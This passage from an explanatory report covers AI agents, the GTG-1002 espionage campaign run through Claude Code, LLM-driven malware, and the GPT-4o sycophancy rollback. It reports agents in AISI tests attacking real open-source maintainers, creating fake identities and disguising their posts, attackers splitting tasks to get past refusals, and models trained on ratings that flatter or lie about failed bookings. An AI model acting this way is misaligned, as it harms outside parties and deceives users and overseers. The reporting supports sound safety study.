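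The formula can also be too pessimistic, since an agent that reads the result of each step can often notice a mistake and recover. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In a simulated attack on a company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, but they still had to complete many dependent steps. They formed hypotheses, tested them and adapted when they met unfamiliar problems. This kind of reliability makes long automated jobs practical, including harmful ones.

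### Connecting the loop to other machines

An agent can only use the tools that someone has connected to it. At first, developers wrote a separate connection for each pair of application and service, so linking 20 applications to 50 services could require 1,000 connections. In November 2024 Anthropic published the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common format for these connections. With MCP, each application and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 70 in this example.

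The adapter on the service's side is an MCP server, which may run on the user's machine or a remote one. When an application connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with a plain-language description of each tool and the information that tool requires. The application passes this list to the model. If the model replies with a call to a tool, the application forwards the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. A calendar's server might offer one tool that finds free times and another that books meetings.

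The model therefore takes in text from each service it uses, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's description, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Companies that connect many tools need to control which ones their agents can reach. PayPal does this with a system for MCP that is separate from its gateway for models.

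Many programs have no such adapter, but an agent can operate them through the screen. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot. With a browser, the software can also send the page's text and buttons, so the model doesn't have to find them in a picture. The computer being operated may be on the user's desk or in another country. Clicking a "delete" button has the same effect whether a person or a model chose to do it, so the model can remotely do whatever the logged-in account allows.

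The same loop can direct a robot, with camera images as results and movements as tools. But the hosted model is too slow to keep a robot balanced. At the 118 tokens a second that vLLM measured for Kimi K3, a 200-token reply takes nearly two seconds, not counting the time to process the image. So software on the robot has to control the motors and avoid obstacles, while the model chooses where to go or what to look for.

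Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried this with a robot vacuum cleaner in *Butter-Bench* (2025). Language models directed the robot through the household tasks involved in fetching butter for someone in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with planning multi-step movements and with social understanding. They are at least a year old, so the score is a poor guide to what current models could do. But the experiment shows that a general-purpose language model can direct a physical machine without being built for it.

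### When agents go beyond their task

Sumner's agents interfered with each other and cut corners, but their mistakes stayed inside his project. Agents with access to the open internet have gone much further, even though the people running them wanted no such thing. (Deliberate misuse, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, is a separate problem.)

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

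| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages and accounts on the website GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of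 real-world harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

The agents had not escaped from their test environment, since AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers to measure what the models could do, whereas ordinary customers get models with the classifiers on. The figure of nine out of 43 runs does not estimate how often Mythos 5 behaves like this, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what others had left behind.

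It is less clear whether the agents disobeyed anyone. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means. Willison held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". He has a point, since AISI chose the set-up and had no monitoring designed to follow the test live. Yet some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and a person hired to test a network would know without being told that deceiving strangers was off limits.

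AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, this time with a simulated internet, and checked whether clearer instructions would help. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, as if the model were already far into a long job. Another model ran the tests and could rewind them to try a different approach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

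Astra often asked for permission before attacking. Software replied automatically that it should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is a risk wherever a program replaces the person giving directions, because a request for approval offers no protection if the software answers it without showing it to anyone.

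The classifiers were off in this test too, and AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be true, since a model may respect the limits of one kind of task and ignore them in another, but they make it hard to accept a single test as proof that a model stays within bounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios that AISI later built to study the July behaviour.

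An agent could also exceed its limits during training, for example by getting past restrictions on its internet access and querying an outside chatbot. The developer could stop the run because it controls the computers the agent runs on. The chatbot's provider would have much less evidence of a problem, since a single query from an agent can look just like a question from a person.

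## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: attackers working through a hosted model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, the programming agent that Sumner later used for the Bun port. Its investigators concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the agent to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI models. Two months after noticing the activity, it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could investigate how the attackers used Claude because they were its customers.

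### What the attackers and the model did

The group attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

The attackers had built software around Claude Code that ran the usual agent loop. It connected Claude through MCP to security-testing tools that anyone can download, and it saved its progress so that a job could continue over several days. Copies of Claude worked on several targets at once. Most of the attackers' own programming went into joining these parts together, and little went into new malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared the group with hundreds of other attackers whom Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score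 of 100 because its software could link attack techniques into a complete operation. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, fewer than some attackers with low risk scores.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators presented the campaign as legitimate security testing and split it into small tasks, none of which looked harmful by itself.

People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the step from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. In another, a person needed five to twenty minutes, while Claude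 worked for two to six hours on a victim's databases, copying account details and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

Claude's results were often wrong. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secrets it had discovered, so the operators had to check its claims. Sumner could check his agents' work with Bun's tests, but spies have no similar test for whether a document is really secret. Anthropic regards these false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

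### How Anthropic stopped it

Anthropic says only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the data. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the attackers' accounts may therefore have kept working for days after Anthropic discovered the first ones.

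The bans also came too late for some victims. During the database job, Claude had created a hidden account that let the attackers return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Closing an attacker's account with the host cuts off access to the model but not to networks the attacker has already entered, so the warning helped these victims more than the ban did.

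### The missing evidence

Security companies usually publish *indicators of compromise* with a report like this, which are traces, such as server addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic's report has none, and critics objected that outsiders could not test its claims without them. The report also does not set out the evidence for blaming the Chinese state, although Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in that conclusion.

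The lack of a published list is partly defensible. Attackers who use common tools leave traces much like those of any security test, so a list might have helped less than usual, and Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and victims. But the attackers must have used some servers and accounts of their own, and publishing those would have let other possible victims check their systems for them.

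Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does include indicators for several groups. It also notes that Microsoft had described part of one group's methods two months earlier, which gives that case some outside support. Even so, The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify. The complaint is fair for the GTG-1002 report but too sweeping for the 2026 one.

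### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, and the shorter web version applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it did not define the unit of work.

The AI's share of the work depends on whether it is measured by actions or by time. Almost any automated attack would exceed the claimed share if actions were counted. If someone presses a key and an ordinary scanning program then checks 10,000 addresses, the program has performed more than 99% of the actions without any intelligence. The human operator accounts for about 1% to 14% of the time in Anthropic's two examples, which fits the claim reasonably well. But those examples leave out the time people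 spent building the software and choosing targets, and perhaps some of the time they spent checking false results. Neither measure reflects how much depended on the few decisions people made.

Anthropic also wrote at first that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing the requests by hand. But scanning software can easily run faster, so we can't tell from the rate how much judgement the model exercised.

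The percentage is best read as a rough estimate of the AI's share of the hands-on work once the system was running. Even if the true share was well below 80%, the danger Anthropic describes would remain, because an operator who only has to check in for a few minutes every couple of hours can supervise attacks on several organisations at once.

### Malware that asks a model for instructions

GTG-1002 directed Claude from outside the victims' networks. In the same month, Google's threat intelligence group described malicious programs that run on a victim's computer and contact a hosted model themselves. Antivirus software can learn to recognise the commands written into ordinary malware's code, but a program that gets its commands from a model may receive different ones each time.

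Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, that attackers had used in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator. While the victim used it, the program queried a model for commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever commands the model returned. The model was a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program reached it through the hosting service Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

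Google judged another program, PROMPTFLUX, to be experimental. Its author designed it to regularly ask Gemini, Google's own model, to rewrite its code. In the version Google examined, the function for installing the new code was switched off, and the program could not break into anything. It requested the latest release of a Gemini model, so Google's upgrades would have reached it automatically, as they reach legitimate customers. A third program, QUIETVAULT, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search it for passwords and keys.

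So far these programs have gained rather little from the models. A competent programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance. The later PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, does more with the model. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The malware can therefore navigate screens that its author never saw.

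A program of this kind depends on its host, because every copy that uses a given API key loses its source of commands when Google disables the account behind that key. PROMPTSPY's developers prepared for this by making the key replaceable remotely, so Google may have to find and disable several accounts.

### SesameOp: a model's address without the model

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating a break-in at an organisation where the attackers had been present for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. The team found a backdoor that Microsoft (2025) named SesameOp. A *backdoor* is a program that lets intruders keep sending commands to a computer they have entered.

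The SesameOp backdoor received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots that can also store text on OpenAI's computers. The attackers wrote the commands themselves and stored them there for the backdoor to fetch and run. They did not need a language model's answers.

The attackers behind SesameOp gained a trusted internet address. A connection from an office computer to an unknown server may look suspicious, while a connection to OpenAI looks like somebody using ChatGPT or a product built on it. A company that blocked the address would also cut off its own staff. The attackers relied on the popularity of OpenAI's service rather than the abilities of its models, and any widely used service that stores text could have served the same purpose.

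| | GTG-1002 | PROMPTSTEAL | SesameOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What contacts the host | The attackers' own agent software | Malware on the victim's computer | Malware on the victim's computer |
| What the attackers gain | Hours of skilled work | Short commands, written on request | A trusted address and some storage |
| If the model refuses | People must do the work or try again | The malware gets no commands | No effect |
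| If the host closes the account | The attackers need another account, but keep their access to victims | Copies that use the account stop getting commands | The attackers lose the channel and need another |

The difference affects which defences help. Better training and better safety classifiers can make a model refuse GTG-1002's tasks or PROMPTSTEAL's requests. They help little against SesameOp, because nobody asks the model for anything harmful. To catch it, OpenAI would have to notice unusual activity on an account, or the victim would have to question why one of its computers was contacting OpenAI.

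Moving to an open-weight model would also affect the attackers differently. APT28 could run Qwen on its own server and keep the model's capabilities, but its malware would have to contact an untrusted address. The attackers behind SesameOp would gain nothing from having their own model.

### What the host can learn

The host of a model can observe an attack in a way that nobody could before hosted models. Police and security companies usually have to reconstruct an attack afterwards from what the intruders left behind. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 asked for, what results came back and which organisations it targeted, including some it had not managed to enter.

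Attackers also reveal information about their operations when they ask a model for help. An Iranian state-backed group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini to help with a program for controlling infected computers. The code contained the address of the group's control server and the key that encrypted its messages. Besides closing the group's accounts, Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

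The host can then use what it learns to improve its defences for every customer at once. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic extended its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. A developer that publishes its model's weights would give up these means of defence, as OpenAI argued in 2024.

But each host sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own service. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a Chinese espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex during one operation. The companies say they share what they find, but somebody has to become suspicious first.

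A host can't easily justify suspecting a user when each request looks ordinary. One attacker told Gemini that he was taking part in a hacking competition, and got help that the model had just refused him. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. To tell the two apart, the host would need to know who is asking and what they will do with the answer, and neither is in the text. If it blocks every doubtful request, it also blocks professionals who test and repair networks.

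### Stolen accounts

A ban works best when the account belongs to the attacker. If thieves steal the API key of the law firm whose program summarises contracts, they can use the model at the firm's expense, and the host records their activity as the firm's. If the host revokes the key to stop them, the firm's program can no longer summarise contracts either.

Anthropic found this pattern repeatedly in 2026. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals suspected of ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI key from one victim and used it against others for about three weeks. In every case the keys came from customers, and Anthropic found no break-in at its own systems.

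Thieves sell stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who offer cheap access to models and replace each key when it stops working. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude credentials. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but it got keys from one company's test system.

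Other attackers register accounts in bulk instead of stealing them. Google describes tools that open accounts automatically and services that pool many of them behind one address. Losing one account then does little to hinder the attacker, and the provider sees a few requests from each of many accounts instead of a large number from one. (Companies that copy models through their interfaces use fraudulent accounts in a similar way.) The provider can look for signs that many accounts share the same equipment, but this means collecting more data about where all its customers' requests come from.

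### The cost to privacy

Monitoring for misuse works because the host can read what users write, and the threat reports show how much it can learn this way. Anthropic traced one espionage operation, which was trying to break into government networks, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in the city of Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates, gave their field of study, and reported that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A provider can learn just as much about a patient, a journalist or a competitor's engineer who uses the same service.

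The host has to check innocent customers too, since it doesn't know beforehand who is guilty. Automatic classifiers reduce the intrusion because most conversations never reach a human reader. But when a classifier wrongly flags a private conversation, someone has to read it to find that it was innocent.

Storing less data protects customers' privacy but makes investigations harder. Under OpenAI's usual 30-day limit, the first requests in a month-long campaign like the French activist's would be close to deletion when the last ones arrived. Customers with zero retention leave even fewer records. No setting gives investigators a full history of attackers and a short one of everyone else. Anthropic's storage and review rule for its Fable models gives up some customer privacy to improve detection. The threat reports give a reason for that choice but no figures on how many innocent customers'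 conversations the reviewers read.

### Has such use grown?

The best numbers come from Guru, Moix and Klein at Anthropic, who studied 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of attackers who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts about which they had enough detail, so the study cannot show how many attackers there were in total or what share of Claude's users they made up.

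The same data suggest that campaigns like GTG-1002's were still unusual. Of the 832 attackers, 69% used Claude to prepare tools such as malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, the activity most closely associated with high risk scores.

By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A Russian espionage group had used Claude throughout its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The Changsha group had targeted about fifty, and its software kept searching for weaknesses while the group's members were away. In one theft by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The French activist had no state backing. Anthropic chose these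 cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. They are good evidence that more kinds of people can now run such campaigns, but not of how many do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards.

Google's reports show a similar progression. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, described attackers using AI to speed up research, deception and the writing of malware. In May, Google described "industrial-scale" use and said it had found the first attack on a previously unknown software flaw that it believed an AI model had helped develop, although probably not Gemini. The September report described an attacker who used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. According to Help Net Security, Google added that it had not yet seen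 anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

Ten weeks later, Google's tone had changed. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes Google's November report, which covers systems that coordinate several agents to scan a target, find a weakness and adjust the attack. One system, which Google linked to activity against French websites, could analyse and exploit weaknesses with no person involved. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, was more measured, saying that attackers were mostly still using known, unpatched weaknesses, only much faster and on a larger scale.

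*Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's announcement of the November findings, also promotes a Google security product that runs on Gemini, so Google has a commercial interest in reporting the threat. Anthropic likewise recommends AI to defenders. These interests are no reason to dismiss their reports, because the two companies are competitors and describe much the same development from separate records. Microsoft's July 2026 report supports less of their account, since it confirms how the Russian group stole data and delivered malware but not how much of the work Claude did.

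Together, the reports make it very likely that attackers were using hosted models more in late 2026 than a year earlier, and for more of each attack. They don't give a rate of growth. Overall use of hosted models also grew quickly in that period, so attackers may or may not account for a larger share of it. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware do not appear in any provider's logs. If bans become more effective, some attackers will probably switch to such models, and providers could then report less misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

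## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' feedback

A host that keeps its users' conversations can use them to catch attackers, but it can also train the next version of the model on them and on the ratings that users give its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on such ratings to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model and since retired. The updated model flattered people heavily. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of the flattery.

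Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that a model agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

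### What changed

OpenAI's staff prepare an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, several *reward signals* score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

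OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published neither the weights of the signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a firmer explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

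### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions without involving real users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an *A/B test* on several candidates, giving each new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it the next day. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery will raise its score in a test that measures approval, so this test could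 hardly have caught the fault.

OpenAI says that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but that they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI is referring only to formal test reports, but the warning sounds vaguer in its version than in the employees'. OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

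### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the host places before each conversation. The change took effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday OpenAI began replacing the model with an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and so quick a recall was possible only because OpenAI hosted the model.

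In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said people were now using an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI did not want to go back further because that would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem. A host can restore only the versions it has, and each combines good and bad changes.

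### From a click to a changed model

A provider that wants to train on feedback first collects conversations and their ratings. The provider can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the facts, the tone or the speed, and people who never click leave no rating. The provider then filters the data, for instance to remove spam, personal details and high ratings for harmful answers. For each filter, a person or another model has to judge which ratings to trust.

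The usual next step is to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. People compared answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned scores that would predict their choices. It used a formula from statistics known as the *Bradley-Terry model*. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

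P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that 50% of people will prefer A. This rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, a perfect fit gives the flattering answer a lead of about 0.4 points, whatever their reasons.

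Thumbs data don't fit this formula directly, because users rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two. A provider can instead train a model to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up, or use a training method designed for single ratings. OpenAI has not said how it turned its thumbs data into a reward.

Finally, the provider trains the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result of this step as

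new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

where *β* is the strength of the optimisation and ∝ means "is proportional to". (RLHF, in the title, stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With a high *β*, a small advantage in reward becomes a large change in behaviour.

An invented example shows how the weights matter. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs, while the flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total is the main reward plus the thumbs score multiplied by a weight *w*, which gives 1.0 + 0.2*w* for the frank answer and 0.7 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one. The flattering answer has the higher total once *w* exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The last column of the table assumes that the model flattered 20% of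 the time before this training and that *β* is 40.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 97% |

When the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the model goes from flattering less than before to flattering most of the time. A team that tested a weight of 0.4 and found it harmless would have had little warning of this change.

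The flattering answer can also come out ahead while the thumbs weight stays the same. Suppose that weight is 0.4 and other new signals reduce the main reward's weight from 1 to 0.8. The frank answer then totals 0.88 and the flattering one 0.92. OpenAI suspects this kind of interaction, in which several changes that each look good alone combine to weaken the signal that kept flattery down.

### Do people's ratings favour flattery?

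As the example assumes, people generally give flattering answers better ratings, but the preference is weaker than the April update might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries. In all three, ties in agreeableness were the most common result.

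Much of the preference was also reasonable, because people liked agreement when the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who rate answers to their own prompts, so they are probably the closest of the three groups to people clicking thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT.

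These results suggest that human feedback does not always teach flattery, but even a weak preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. A reward model that learned only this preference would score agreeable answers about 0.35 higher, and strong optimisation could then make the trained model habitually agreeable.

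Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Gentle optimisation makes the trained model agree more if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average, and less if it scores correction higher. Strong optimisation can depart from this rule, because a few agreeable answers with very high scores may outweigh many ordinary ones. The effect nearly disappears when a model is so confident in the correct answer that it almost never gives the sycophantic one before this training, because there is then little to amplify.

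They tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief to each question. They then generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

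Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that is consistent with it. A paid rater who did not write the question may not hold the belief. If this conjecture is right, thumbs data are especially prone to the bias, since the user who clicks has nearly always written the prompt. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. This requires detecting such agreement reliably during training, which is hard when the model agrees by leaving something out.

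Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. Companies increasingly use language models as judges in training, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when a judge's instructions stress values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model trained with such a judge agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The users were synthetic and each test had only one question, but the result is stronger evidence that memory adds to sycophancy than OpenAI had in May 2025.

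### How far a model may go for a good rating

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on users' ratings could produce much worse behavior than flattery. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with safety training, talk to users played by other language models. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the process.

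In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated the model well if it encouraged them, and after a few rounds of training it did so.

The researchers then changed this second scenario so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. A host that judges a model by averages could miss this, because 98% of the conversations look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

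The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking scenario it led the trained model to start talking users out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

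Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward it. The model was also much weaker than current ones, and real services combine ratings with other rewards. OpenAI's main reward, for example, was supposed to limit sycophancy. But the GPT-4o update later made the risk they identified more plausible, and the experiment is a reason to check how a model treats particular groups of users as well as how it behaves on average.

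### What sycophancy does to users

People may prefer an agreeable model and still be worse off for using it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from a web forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in every chosen case, but the models endorsed what the person had done in 51% of cases on average.

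The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that expressed disapproval of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to want to use the sycophantic model again. Users with the same preferences would make a version like HH win an A/B test.

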